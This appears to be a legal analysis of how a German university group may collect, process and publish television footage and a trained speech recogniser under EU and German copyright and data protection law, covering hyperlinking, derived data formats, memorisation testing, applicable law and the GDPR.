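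According to European Sources Online's summary of *Svensson* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a website owner may link, without the rightholders' permission, to works that are freely accessible on another site. The rightholders have already offered those works to all internet users, so the link reaches no new public. The group can therefore publish links to programmes in an open media library.

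Once a broadcaster removes a programme, the link no longer gives anyone access to it. The group can leave the link in the table as a record of what it used. The table should list the address of the programme's page, not the video file, because the reasoning of *Svensson* does not cover a link to a file left on the server after the page has gone. Replacing dead links with links to copies that strangers have uploaded would be riskier still.

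In *GS Media* (2016), the Court considered a Dutch website's links to leaked photographs that had been uploaded to a file-hosting service without authorisation. SCL's *Hyperlinking Judgment from CJEU* (2016) reports that a link to an unlawful copy is not a communication to the public if the person posting it seeks no financial gain and does not know that the copy is unlawful. The Court presumes that knowledge when links are posted for profit. IPPT's *Illegality of posting hyperlinks to protected works*, which reproduces part of the judgment, shows that the presumption is rebuttable.

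Because the university distributes its table of links for free, it is not automatically liable if one of the thousands of links leads to an unauthorised clip. It should still leave out the obviously unauthorised clips that it excludes from its own corpus, and remove a link promptly after a credible complaint. A company that sold the same table would have to show that it had checked the links, which would be expensive for 6,000 clips from a video platform.

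The group might also build a page on which visitors can play the clips in the broadcaster's embedded player. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-392/19 VG Bild-Kunst v Stiftung Preußischer Kulturbesitz* (2021) that embedding freely accessible works needs permission if it circumvents the rightholder's measures against embedding. Only effective technical measures count, because it could otherwise be difficult to tell whether the rightholder objected. Terms of use that prohibit embedding are therefore not enough.

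Preview images on such a page are riskier than the player because the group would store them on its own server. Shrinking them does not reduce the risk if viewers can still recognize the original elements.

### Numerical features and key points

Whether numerical features can be published again depends on what somebody can recover from them. The group should treat detailed frequency values as recordings, because software can turn them back into intelligible speech. A single list of 512 numbers that summarises the voice and language of a five-second clip is much safer to publish.

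The group should test features between these extremes before publishing them, for example by training a small model to turn them back into sound and checking whether listeners understand the result. Iacino and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed text from a language model's vectors, but only when they had the program that produced the vectors. The group should therefore be careful about publishing detailed speech features together with the program that computed them.

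To represent the picture, researchers often publish key points, the positions of joints, fingers and facial features in each frame. *SignVerse-2M* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records 18 points for the body, 68 for the face and 21 for each hand, at 24 frames per second. The files contain none of the person's clothing or background. For a newsreader, this removes nearly everything the film producer could claim. The producer could still argue that the movements come from its recording, but few viewers would recognise a programme from a moving stick figure.

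Sign language is an exception because much of the expression is in the movement. Fang and colleagues chose key points because these preserve the signing while removing the signer's appearance. If a signer performs a poem, the key points may therefore contain the poem, much as a transcript would. Dance raises the same problem, since § 2 UrhG protects choreography. Key points from a signed weather forecast are less worrying because the content is mostly factual and the phrases are routine.

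### What video researchers can learn from derived text formats

Raue and Schöch, in *Zugang zu großen Textkorpora des 20. und 21. Jahrhunderts*, investigated how to reduce the information in a text until copyright no longer covers it. NFDI, Germany's national research data infrastructure, now describes four basic operations for doing this, which are deleting, keeping, replacing and rearranging parts of the source. They apply to anything from a single word to a whole corpus, and all four also work for video.

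| Operation | In a text | In a video |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove rare phrases | Remove the sound, or the picture |
| Keep | Keep only word counts | Keep only the pitch of the voice |
| Replace | Replace nouns with the label "noun" | Replace people with key points |
| Rearrange | Shuffle the words | Shuffle the subtitles of a whole programme |

Shuffling protects long passages better than short ones. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, trained small language models to restore the word order of shuffled English sentences. The models exactly restored about 23% of sentences from conversations, which averaged about 12 words, but almost none from books, which averaged about 47 words.

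A five-second clip contains about 12 words of narration, so shuffling the words within each clip gives little protection. The researchers also chose versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, whose original training included no normal English. Current models would almost certainly restore far more of the word order. The group should instead shuffle all 9,000 words of a one-hour documentary together, which destroys the word order but leaves the file useful for studying vocabulary.

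It is unclear how hard it must be to reconstruct the original from published data before the data no longer count as a reproduction. Iacino and colleagues find a limit of "reasonable effort" sensible, but concede that copyright law contains no such standard and that data currently seem to count as a reproduction if the original can be reconstructed at all, whatever the effort. The Munich court's strict approach to memorised lyrics supports their caution. A format that is safe today can become risky once better software appears.

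The group must also consider its releases together. If one file contains every odd-numbered word of the narration and another every even-numbered word, neither reads as a script, but anyone can combine them. Iacino and colleagues think a judge might hold such coordinated releases against the group.

§ 14 UrhG also gives authors the right to object to distortions of their work. A scriptwriter might complain that shuffled sentences make the writing look incompetent. The risk is small if the file is clearly labelled as data for software, and smaller still if it contains only single words.

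### Transcripts and subtitles

A full transcript of the river documentary, whether typed by a person or generated by a machine, copies the script. The group therefore needs permission to publish it or any subtitles that are themselves protected works.

Cutting the transcript into short pieces does not solve the problem. A five-second clip contains about eleven words, and an extract of that length may already be protected under *Infopaq*. Iacino and colleagues note that German courts now usually refuse to protect slogans and other very short texts, so many individual clips would probably be unprotected. But in *Infopaq* the Court of Justice also considered the combined effect of extracts. If the group publishes all the clips with time codes, users can put them in order and read the whole script.

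An exception in § 48 UrhG permits people to publish speeches from public parliamentary debates, though not in a collection that consists mainly of one speaker's speeches. The group could therefore publish transcripts of Bundestag debates. The exception does not cover a presenter's commentary or the broadcaster's footage.

For everything else, the group could publish its annotations without the words. Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, developed a method for novels, building on earlier work with dialogue from television series. It has three steps:

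1. The publisher of the corpus turns each word into a code with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but very hard to reverse, and cuts the code short so that many words share it.
2. The publisher releases the codes and the annotations, for example a label that marks a word as a person's name.
3. Users who have the text calculate the codes for their own copy and match the two sequences, which attaches the annotations to the right words.

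Amalvy and colleagues correctly matched 98.7% to 99.79% of words across editions of the same novels when the editions were similar enough. A laboratory that downloads the subtitles itself could use the group's annotations in the same way, even if the broadcaster has since corrected a few typing errors.

They argue that the codes contain no readable text and therefore copy nothing. This depends on how short the codes are. If a language has *V* word forms and a code has *b* bits, the average number of words that share a code is

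$$\frac{V}{2^b}.$$

With 100,000 word forms and 8-bit codes, about 390 words share each code. A single code therefore reveals little, but the codes appear in the order of the text. A language model that predicts the next word fairly well can use the code to rule out about 255 of every 256 alternatives, which often leaves one plausible word. Amalvy and colleagues admit that one of their own techniques, which uses a language model to guess missing words, could in theory help someone reconstruct a text, but they consider this impractical without a nearly identical copy. That may be too optimistic given how good language models have become, so the group should use very short codes and test whether a strong model can recover the text from them before publication.

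### Clips, still frames and complete files

Related rights make even very short clips risky. In *Pelham* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a two-second rhythm sequence that a producer had sampled from a Kraftwerk recording. As Iacino and colleagues explain, using such a sample is a reproduction unless it has been changed so much that listeners cannot recognise it. The judgment concerned music producers, but the right of film producers has almost the same wording, and a five-second clip of narration is more than twice as long as that sample. Altering the clips until nobody recognised them would make them useless for speech research. German law was already strict before *Pelham*. In *TV-Total* (2007), the Federal Court of Justice found that a comedy show had infringed another broadcaster's rights with a 20-second excerpt.

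The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the pastiche exception on 14 April 2026, when the dispute over the Kraftwerk sample returned to it. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-590/23* (2026) describes the exception as a balance between copyright and artistic freedom. IPPT's *CJEU* (2026) reports that the exception is not a catch-all. The new creation must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and engage with it in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue. A video essay that parodies nature documentaries could meet these conditions, but a folder of clips sorted by dialect could not. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU* adds that the test is objective, so declaring that the dataset was meant as a pastiche would not help the group.

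Quotation is more useful, but only for a few examples. § 51 UrhG allows people to quote published works to the extent that the purpose justifies. If the group's paper explains why the recogniser confuses two dialect words, it can include the clip where this happens. It can also show a still frame if it discusses the frame's caption. The paper must name the source, and each excerpt must support a point in the paper. Publishing 4.3 million training clips would not be quotation, because the paper cannot discuss them all.

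A still frame without such a purpose needs permission, because German law protects single film frames too.

The group can publish complete files only with the rightholders' permission or once all rights have expired. On video platforms, Creative Commons licences sometimes supply the permission. The speech dataset YODAS (2023) contains more than 500,000 hours collected from YouTube on this basis. However, an uploader's licence does not cover other people's music in the background.

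### How other groups have released their datasets

Sign-language researchers have worked with television for longer than most other researchers because many channels show an interpreter next to the presenter. Their datasets range from complete footage to only links.

| Dataset | Source | Size | What users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather (2012, extended 2018) | German television | 3 hours, later 11 | Video and text |
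| YouTube-8M (2016) | YouTube | About 8 million videos | Labels and features |
| BOBSL (2021) | BBC | 1,467 hours | Video, under licence |
| YouTube-SL-25 (2025) | YouTube | 3,207 hours | Video identifiers |
| SignVerse-2M (2026) | YouTube | 3,207 hours | Key points and subtitles |

RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather is a collection of signed weather forecasts. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) counts seven signers in the first version and nine in the later one. The frames are only 210 by 260 pixels, according to *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (2026), but viewers can easily recognise the broadcast in them. The first version appeared six years before Germany had any mining exception, and the present exceptions would not cover its publication either. A group that wants to publish similar footage today cannot treat the collection as a precedent and needs the broadcaster's permission.

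BOBSL shows how such permission can work. The BBC took part in the project and lets academic researchers who sign an agreement use the footage for non-commercial research. Outside researchers can then check published results against the original video, which they cannot fully do with links or key points. The disadvantage is that the BBC decides who may use the data and for what. German public broadcasters could offer a similar licence for dialect research, and the group would do well to ask them before deciding to publish only a table of links.

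For YouTube-8M, Google published labels and compressed features for roughly one frame per second, but no video. The features were good enough for sorting videos by topic, but would be of no use for studying lip movements. Later researchers can recover what the features leave out only if the video is still online.

SignVerse-2M avoids part of this problem by preserving movement in detail. Fang and colleagues processed 39,196 videos, which took more than 80 graphics processors about five months. Other laboratories can use the release without repeating that work, even when the videos disappear. But each video's folder also contains its subtitle files, which under German law are probably a greater copyright risk than the key points of most speakers. The group could release its data in the same way but leave out the subtitles.

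Later datasets can also inherit problems from earlier ones. *SignNet-1M* (2026) combines about 2,058 hours from several German, American and Chinese sign-language corpora and keeps their translations and time stamps unchanged. If a source corpus lacked permission for its subtitles, the combined dataset has the same defect. Anyone who builds on such a collection should check the terms of every source, because the collection's publisher cannot grant rights it never had.

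When rightholders object, a publisher of links is in a much better position than a publisher of works. Kneschke's suit did not concern LAION's published table of links. By contrast, the host of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books for training language models, took the files offline in August 2023 after a complaint from the Danish group Rights Alliance, but other people had already copied them. A university that published clips by mistake could not delete copies that others had already made either.

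### Publishing the trained model

The group can publish the weights of its recogniser if they contain no protected passages, since nobody owns the general relationship between German sounds and words. If the model has memorised part of a script, the weights are a copy of that part under the Munich court's reasoning. Uploading them creates another copy, which the mining exceptions do not cover.

Whether the upload would also make the script available to the public is less certain. LG München I remarked that a work that is hard to extract from a model may not be publicly accessible, although the model still contains a copy. This distinction is not a safe basis for the group's upload, because infringing the reproduction right alone is enough for an injunction.

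The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue and the extent of its use of the lyrics, and held it liable for damages. The judgment is under appeal. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own servers, but a university cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

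Offering the recogniser only as an online service would give the group more control. In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar proposes that a chatbot provider should be responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *asunto C-250/25*, 2026). A filter that blocks long passages from the training subtitles could be such a measure, but the copy in the weights would remain.

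The group should therefore test for memorisation before it publishes anything. LG München I describes two methods. A tester who knows the training data can compare it with the model's output for simple inputs. Otherwise, the tester can measure the probability the model assigns to its output, which is unusually high for memorised text. The group has both the training data and the weights, so it can combine the methods.

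It can give the model silence in place of the narrator's voice and calculate how well it predicts each subtitle anyway. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the words of the subtitle, and $p$ is the probability the model gives each word, given the previous ones. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely words each time. At 1.1, the next word is almost certain, and the model would produce an eleven-word passage correctly about 35% of the time ($1.1^{-11} \approx 0.35$).

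The group needs results from programmes outside the corpus for comparison, as in the test with half a sentence followed by silence. It can then let the model freely continue the passages with suspiciously low perplexity and compare the output with the subtitles.

A random sample is too small for this purpose. If the group tests 1,000 clips and finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Among 4.3 million clips, that would be nearly 13,000 memorised passages. The group can instead calculate the perplexity of every clip with less computation than one training pass, because this requires only the model's predictions and no changes to its weights.

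Silence may also fail to trigger some memorised passages. A recogniser might output the words of a programme's introduction only when given its opening music, so the group should repeat the test with jingles, applause and background noise. It should not use the narrator's speech, since a correct transcript would then show only that the recogniser works.

If the test finds a protected passage, the safest remedy is to remove the repeated clips that probably caused it, retrain the model and run the test again. The group could instead train the existing model further on other material until the passage no longer appears, but this may make the passage harder to trigger without removing it from the weights.

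## Which country's law applies?

The German rules on research mining cover only copying in Germany. Copyright is territorial, meaning each country grants its own rights, so the river documentary has separate German, Dutch and American copyrights. Under Article 8(1) of the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court judges an infringement by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. The court would apply German law to the broadcaster's claim over a copy on a disk in Cologne and Dutch law to its claim over one in Utrecht.

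Neither the researcher's nationality nor the video's origin affects which country's law applies, but the video's origin can affect which rights exist under that law. Under the Berne Convention, authors from nearly every country have copyright in Germany, but §§ 126 and 128 UrhG limit the related rights of producers from outside the EU. An American clip may therefore involve fewer rights in Germany than a French one.

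The group and its partners cannot avoid the problem by agreeing that German law governs their project, because Article 8(3) of the Regulation does not allow parties to choose the law for copyright infringement. Such a clause settles only what the partners owe each other under the contract.

### Where does a download take place?

Suppose a researcher in Cologne runs a scraping script that downloads a video from a server in Ireland to storage the university rents in Finland. The lasting copy is in Finland, so Finnish law determines whether the university may make and keep it. If the video passes through the researcher's computer, the copies in that computer's memory fall under German law. The Irish server only sends the file, and the university stores nothing there.

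GEMA's case against the music generator Suno supports applying the law of the country where the copies are stored. Suno hosts its website in the United States, but an outside provider kept the model on servers close to users, including some servers in Germany. GEMA argued that Suno had accepted this even if it had not chosen the region. LG München I applied German law to the copies in Germany and prohibited them.

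The location of the disk is a better test than the location of the person who starts the script. Using the person's location would be convenient for a German university, but it would let anyone choose a favourable law by starting the script from abroad. Cloud providers sometimes move files between countries without telling the customer, so the group should rent storage that stays in Germany and have the provider confirm this in the contract.

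### The research exception in other member states

Every member state had to introduce Article 3 of the DSM Directive, but the national versions differ, most clearly on sharing.

| | Who may copy | Storage | Sharing copies with partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 60d UrhG | Research organisations, heritage institutions, non-commercial individuals | As long as research or checking requires; no express rule for individuals | Delimited circle for joint research; individual reviewers |
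| Austria, § 42h of the Copyright Act | Much the same | As long as the research purpose, including checking, justifies it | Much the same as in Germany |
| France, Article L. 122-5-3 of the Intellectual Property Code | Research organisations, heritage institutions, and others acting at their request | For scientific research, including checking | No express rule |
| Italy, Article 70-ter of the Copyright Act | Research organisations, heritage institutions | For scientific research, including checking | No express rule for copies |
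| Netherlands, Article 15n of the Copyright Act | Research organisations, heritage institutions | For scientific research, including checking | No express rule |

An independent dialect researcher could therefore rely on the research exception in Vienna or Cologne, but they would have to use the general exception and respect rightsholders' reservations in Utrecht.

France is stricter than Germany about company involvement in research bodies. The French exception does not apply if a company that is a shareholder or member of the research body has privileged access to the results, even if the company does not control the body. A joint institute in which a carmaker holds 10% of the shares and sees the results early would lose the exception in France, but in Germany it would do so only if the carmaker also had decisive influence. However, the French text expressly allows others to mine on a research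 body's behalf, including in a non-profit partnership with private companies.

The Italian provision also permits researchers to communicate their results to the public if they express those results in new original works. An article about dialects would qualify, but a folder of television clips would not, because it is source material rather than a new work.

Three of these countries follow the Directive in having no sharing rule. A partner there may still be able to rely on another national research exception, as German researchers can for extracts under § 60c.

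### One rule for teaching, none for mining

EU lawmakers avoided this patchwork for online teaching. Article 5 of the DSM Directive permits digital uses to illustrate teaching. When a school or university makes such a use through a secure electronic environment, Article 5(3) treats it as taking place only in the country where the institution is established. A lecturer in Cologne can therefore show a film extract on a password-protected course page to students in Lisbon and Warsaw under German law alone.

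The Directive contains no such rule for mining, and the omission looks deliberate because the two exceptions are only two articles apart. This weakens the argument for applying the teaching rule by analogy, which is that a research server with personal accounts is as secure as a course page. The group also cannot present its project as teaching, because training a recogniser on thousands of hours of programmes does not illustrate a lesson.

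### The partners in Vienna and Utrecht

Suppose the group's two foreign partners are universities in Vienna and Utrecht, and the German university sends each of them a disk with the corpus. German law must permit the German university to make its copies and pass them on. Each partner's national law must permit any copies that partner makes. Austria has an exception very close to the German one. The Dutch exception allows the Utrecht university to copy the corpus for its own mining, provided it has lawful access.

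Whether receiving a corpus from a German partner counts as lawful access is untested. Recital 14 includes access by "other lawful means", and a transfer that German law permits seems to qualify. A broadcaster could reply that the Dutch legislature created no right to share, so German law cannot make it lawful to receive the copies in the Netherlands. Utrecht has the better argument, because lawful access concerns how the miner obtained the work and does not require an exception in the miner's own country. Utrecht must still delete the corpus when the joint project ends, even if Dutch law would allow longer storage, because § 60d(4) allows the German university to share it only on the condition that access then ends.

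Online access raises the same issue. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar*, a 2012 case about the database right, the Court of Justice held that sending data from a server in one member state to users in another takes place at least in the users' country if the sender targets people there. If a court treated the project's members as a public, Dutch law would therefore also apply to offering them the corpus. A short, fixed list of members is probably not a public, and because that concept comes from EU law, the answer should be the same in all three countries.

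Letting the partners work on the group's own server in Germany is also the safest arrangement across borders. When a researcher in Utrecht logs in, starts a training run and plays clips to check a transcript, the lasting copies and the copies for training are all in Germany. The researcher's computer makes only fleeting copies in Utrecht. The exception for temporary copies in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, which every member state had to adopt, should cover them. If the Utrecht partner needs its own corpus, it can download openly available programmes itself under Dutch law.

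### Training outside the EU

The company that lends the group computing power might prefer to train its own recogniser in a data centre in Virginia. Copies made there fall under US law, which has no special exception for mining. Courts instead apply the general fair use doctrine, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

Any copy the company first makes in Germany still needs a German exception. The company would also have to consider German law when it brings the finished model back to Germany. If the model has memorised a passage of narration, on the Munich court's reasoning each installation on a German server makes a new copy of that passage, wherever the model was trained.

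It is less clear whether EU copyright law could apply to the training itself. Szpunar devotes a separate part of his opinion in *Like Company v Google* to this question, which is one of the training questions he advised the judges not to answer in the pending case. IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that at the hearing he asked Google where the training took place and referred to the Rome II Regulation, under which the law of that country would apply. He considers, however, that the EU right of press publishers may legitimately apply to the chatbot's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality.

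Under recital 106 of the AI Act, by contrast, the duty in Article 53(1)(c) to have a policy on copyright and reservations applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. Lawmakers wanted to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

The Act sets a condition for selling in the EU, much as a toy safety standard applies to toys made abroad. It does not make a copy in Virginia an infringement of German copyright, though critics object that it looks like EU copyright law for the whole world. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a broadcaster cannot sue for copyright infringement merely because the provider has no adequate policy. The reference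 to other jurisdictions appears only in a recital, which helps to interpret the Article but cannot create a duty by itself.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the duty to have a copyright policy. A company that trained a general-purpose model abroad and published its weights for anyone to use would therefore need such a policy. A company that trained only a speech recogniser probably would not.

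### A Munich court applies US copyright law

In *GEMA v Suno*, the court also ruled on the copies Suno had made in the United States, applying US law. *Throwing comity to the wind* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) calls this "stunning" and criticises the court for ruling on conduct outside Germany.

The criticism conflates which court may hear a claim with which law that court applies. The Munich judges respected territoriality in their choice of law, because they judged American copying by American law. Whether they should have heard the claim at all is more debatable. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that a court outside a defendant's home country would normally decide only on infringements in its own territory. In *Muscles from Munich*, written before the judgment, Lutzi (2026) identified jurisdiction as GEMA's main obstacle and pointed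 to a little-known provision that might overcome it.

That provision is § 131 of the German act on collecting societies. If different courts are responsible for a society's claims against the same infringer, the society may bring all the claims before one of those courts. Lawmakers had in mind event organisers who moved from town to town and played music without a licence. The judges extended the rule across borders because German courts generally derive their international jurisdiction from the rules on local jurisdiction. They added that the case had a sufficient link to Germany anyway, since GEMA is based there and most of the authors are German. A data centre in another country is very different from a travelling event, so a higher court might well read the provision more narrowly.

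On fair use, the court compared the case with *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which a US judge had allowed training on books that the company had bought. The judge stressed that the authors had not complained of infringing outputs. GEMA did complain of them, and the Munich court rejected fair use because Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the songs. This part of the ruling therefore rests on the same outputs, some of which GEMA obtained only after many attempts. The court did not decide whether the model's weights are copies under US law, because GEMA's US claim did not include them.

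Only collecting societies can use § 131, so a broadcaster could not rely on it against an American company. It would not need § 131 against the German university or a German company, because defendants based in Germany can generally be sued there for what they do abroad. The court then applies the foreign law. If the group moves its training to Virginia, it may have to argue fair use under American law before a German court.

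### Foreign websites and published datasets

Publication raises a further problem, because people in almost every country can open a web page. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Nägele, Henn and colleagues, 2026) reports a Federal Court of Justice decision of 5 December 2024 on when a foreign website infringes German copyright. A clothing manufacturer had found its product photographs in Google's image search. The photographs linked to two shops that a German company ran under Kazakh and Ukrainian web addresses, although the shops no longer displayed the pictures.

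The manufacturer lost, and the IPKat's *One copyright to rule them all?* (2025) reports that the judges adopted a test from trade mark law. If the focus of the conduct is abroad, German copyright applies only if the use has a sufficient connection to Germany. To decide this, a court must weigh the effect on the rightholder's interests in Germany against the defendant's position, including whether access from Germany is an unavoidable technical side effect or something the defendant deliberately benefits from.

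Most of the evidence suggested little connection to Germany. The shops used Cyrillic script and foreign currencies and did not deliver to Germany, and the same company offered German customers a more convenient German shop. A few German product descriptions did not change the result. The lack of geo-blocking did not change it either, because the effect in Germany was small. The manufacturer objected that a test based on market effects does not suit copyright, which also protects authors' personal interests. The judges answered that a court must consider all effects relevant to copyright, which can include harm to an author's name or reputation in Germany.

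The test does not determine which court may hear the case. In an earlier judgment, *Kein Schadensersatzanspruch bei Fotonutzung im Internet bei fehlendem Inlandsbezug* (2024), the Munich Local Court (AG München) accepted that German courts have jurisdiction once people in Germany can open the photographs, but still required a domestic connection to find an infringement.

For datasets, the ruling mainly protects foreign publishers. Suppose a university in Almaty publishes clips from a German documentary with Kazakh translations, on a page in Kazakh, to train translation software for local schools. A German researcher could download the clips, but that possibility alone would not make the publication an infringement of German copyright. German law is more likely to apply to a dataset of German dialects on a server in California. Its page is probably in English, as research pages usually are,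 so the page's language is weak evidence of its audience. The language of the recordings is much stronger evidence, since laboratories in Germany are obvious users. The dataset would also affect a broadcaster that licenses its archive to those laboratories.

The ruling does not help the university group if it publishes clips itself. The group works in Germany and addresses German researchers, so the focus of its conduct is in Germany. Uploading the files to a foreign repository would not change that, and the copies on the repository's servers would make another country's law apply as well. A table of links or a set of word counts is much easier to publish internationally, because it does not need an exception that might not apply in other countries.

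## What does data protection law add?

The mining exceptions cover the rights of the people who made the programmes, but the university group must also consider the people who appear in them. Article 28 of the DSM Directive leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fully applicable. A download that § 60d UrhG permits can still be unlawful because of how the group handles faces, voices and statements.

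Under Article 4(1) GDPR, information counts as personal data if it concerns a person whom somebody has identified or could identify. A presenter named in a caption is identified, and a passer-by interviewed on the regional news is identifiable because her neighbours would recognise her. Downloading, cutting and storing her interview, and training a model on it, are all "processing", and each needs a legal basis under Article 6.

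### Public availability is not an exemption

The GDPR has no exemption for material that everyone can watch. Article 14 requires those who collect personal data from a source other than the person concerned to disclose whether that source was publicly accessible, which would make no sense if public data were exempt.

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats public availability as one of several factors in deciding whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training. Others are their relationship with the developer, the privacy settings of the source, and whether they know that their data is online. A news presenter knows that the media library keeps the programme, but a passer-by in the background of a report may not know that he was filmed.

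### The legal basis

A public university will normally rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest. The task must have a basis in law, which for research is usually the state's higher education act and its data protection act. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f), when performing their tasks, but a private research institute can, and so can the company that wants to sell its own recogniser.

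A developer relying on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test, which is unrelated to the copyright test of the same name. First, according to the EDPB, the interest must be lawful, precisely described and real. "Developing a recogniser for German subtitles" would pass this step, but "possible future AI products" would not. Second, the processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the aim. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not override the developer's. A public task also requires necessity, so the university faces much the same questions about how much data it collects.

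Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test. Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* mentions two from the opinion: excluding content about vulnerable people and not collecting from websites that object to scraping. Because of the second, a data protection authority could still count a broadcaster's objection to scraping against the project, even though the research exception lets the university ignore the broadcaster's reservation under copyright law.

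The company that lends computing power acts as the university's "processor" as long as it only follows instructions. DFN explains that the contract must require the company to delete or return the data at the end, whichever the university chooses. If the company breaks its instructions and somebody suffers harm, most legal writers think the university is still liable and has to recover the money from the company. If the company trains its own recogniser on the recordings, it needs its own legal basis.

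### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected a consumer association's application for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The application covered what adults had published on Facebook and Instagram, including photos, videos and sound.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits, and saw no equally effective alternative. It found that users should have expected anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced, to be used for training. For older posts, it relied on users' ability to object or make their posts private. It also gave weight to Meta's partial removal of identifying details and to the roughly six weeks users had to decide.

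The ruling supports the view that training can be a legitimate interest, but it helps scrapers much less than it helps Meta. People who appear in a regional news programme have no account settings to change and receive no email about the training. The judges remarked that web scraping would intrude considerably more on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not work there. They also examined the case only summarily. heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the judgment is final, although the parties can still bring main proceedings.

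Later decisions have added little on training itself. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected another urgent application against Meta. It did not examine the merits because the claimant had known of the plans since April but waited until a month after the training began (Beckmann, *OLG Schleswig-Holstein*, 2026). In December 2025 the Munich Higher Regional Court ruled on Meta's tools for collecting data from other companies' websites. It found that processing such data unfiltered violates the principle of data minimisation (OLG München, *Unzulässige Bereitstellung eines Tools zur Off-Site-Datenverarbeitung*, 2025). Tracking web users is more intrusive than transcribing television, but the ruling still suggests that downloading everything and filtering it later is legally risky.

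### Changes under negotiation

On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their position on amending the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article that would expressly allow developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people would keep their right to object, and that Germany voted against the overall position. The amendments are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

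The new article would help the company more than the public university, which cannot rely on legitimate interests for its research anyway. The proposed definition of "scientific research" matters more for the university, since the GDPR relaxes several duties for research. Wyber reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) that some members of Parliament want to confirm that training and testing AI systems can be research, while others want to exclude AI development. If the second group prevailed, the relaxed duties could stop applying to the AI development at the centre of the university's project. Wyber adds that the definition could also influence copyright law, where the Commission is considering a harmonised research exception. On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* still called for amendments defining research by its methods rather than its expected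 use.

The best current guidance is a draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* reports that the draft also covers companies and uses six factors to identify genuine research, including a methodical approach and respect for ethical standards. The group's record of methods, kept for copyright purposes, would be useful evidence here too.

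### Sensitive statements

Article 9 GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, unless an exception applies. News programmes contain a lot of such data, for example when a patient describes her treatment or a passer-by says how he will vote. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that the prohibition also covers data from which somebody can infer such facts. A video of a woman signing about her own deafness is therefore health data, even if the researchers only want to study her hand movements.

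In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that the collector cannot separate out at the time of collection. With 5,000 hours of television, the group should assume that the prohibition covers its whole dataset.

One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It probably applies when a video blogger talks about his own depression, but not when he talks about his sister's. The Cologne court accepted this limit but permitted the training on another ground. Drawing on a ruling about search engines, it held that when a developer does not target sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. The comparison is doubtful, because a search engine leads users to pages that others have published, whereas a developer makes its own copy and trains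 on it. The judges acknowledged that the main proceedings might require a reference to the Court of Justice.

Article 9(2)(j) GDPR offers the university a safer route, since it allows research on sensitive data if national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. For private institutes and companies, § 27(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) permits such research where it requires the data and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the person concerned. State universities generally follow the research clause in their own state's data protection act, such as § 17 in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the conditions vary by state.

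The group has a good case for passing such a balancing test because it cuts the sound into five-second clips, does not need the speakers' names and has no interest in their opinions. A project that sorted talk-show guests by party and searched their voices for signs of illness would be much less likely to pass.

### When a voice or face becomes biometric data

An ordinary recording of a face or voice is personal data but not biometric data. Under Article 4(14) GDPR, data becomes biometric when specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. Photographs are therefore not automatically biometric data (Recital 51). Article 9 applies to biometric data if it is processed to identify someone uniquely.

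| What the software does | Biometric data under Article 9? |
|---|---|
| Stores the clip or converts it into frequency values for transcription | No |
| Finds the passages in which somebody is speaking | No |
| Separates speaker 1 from speaker 2 within one programme | Probably not |
| Finds the same voice across the whole archive | Probably yes, even without a name |
| Compares a face with a gallery of known people | Yes |

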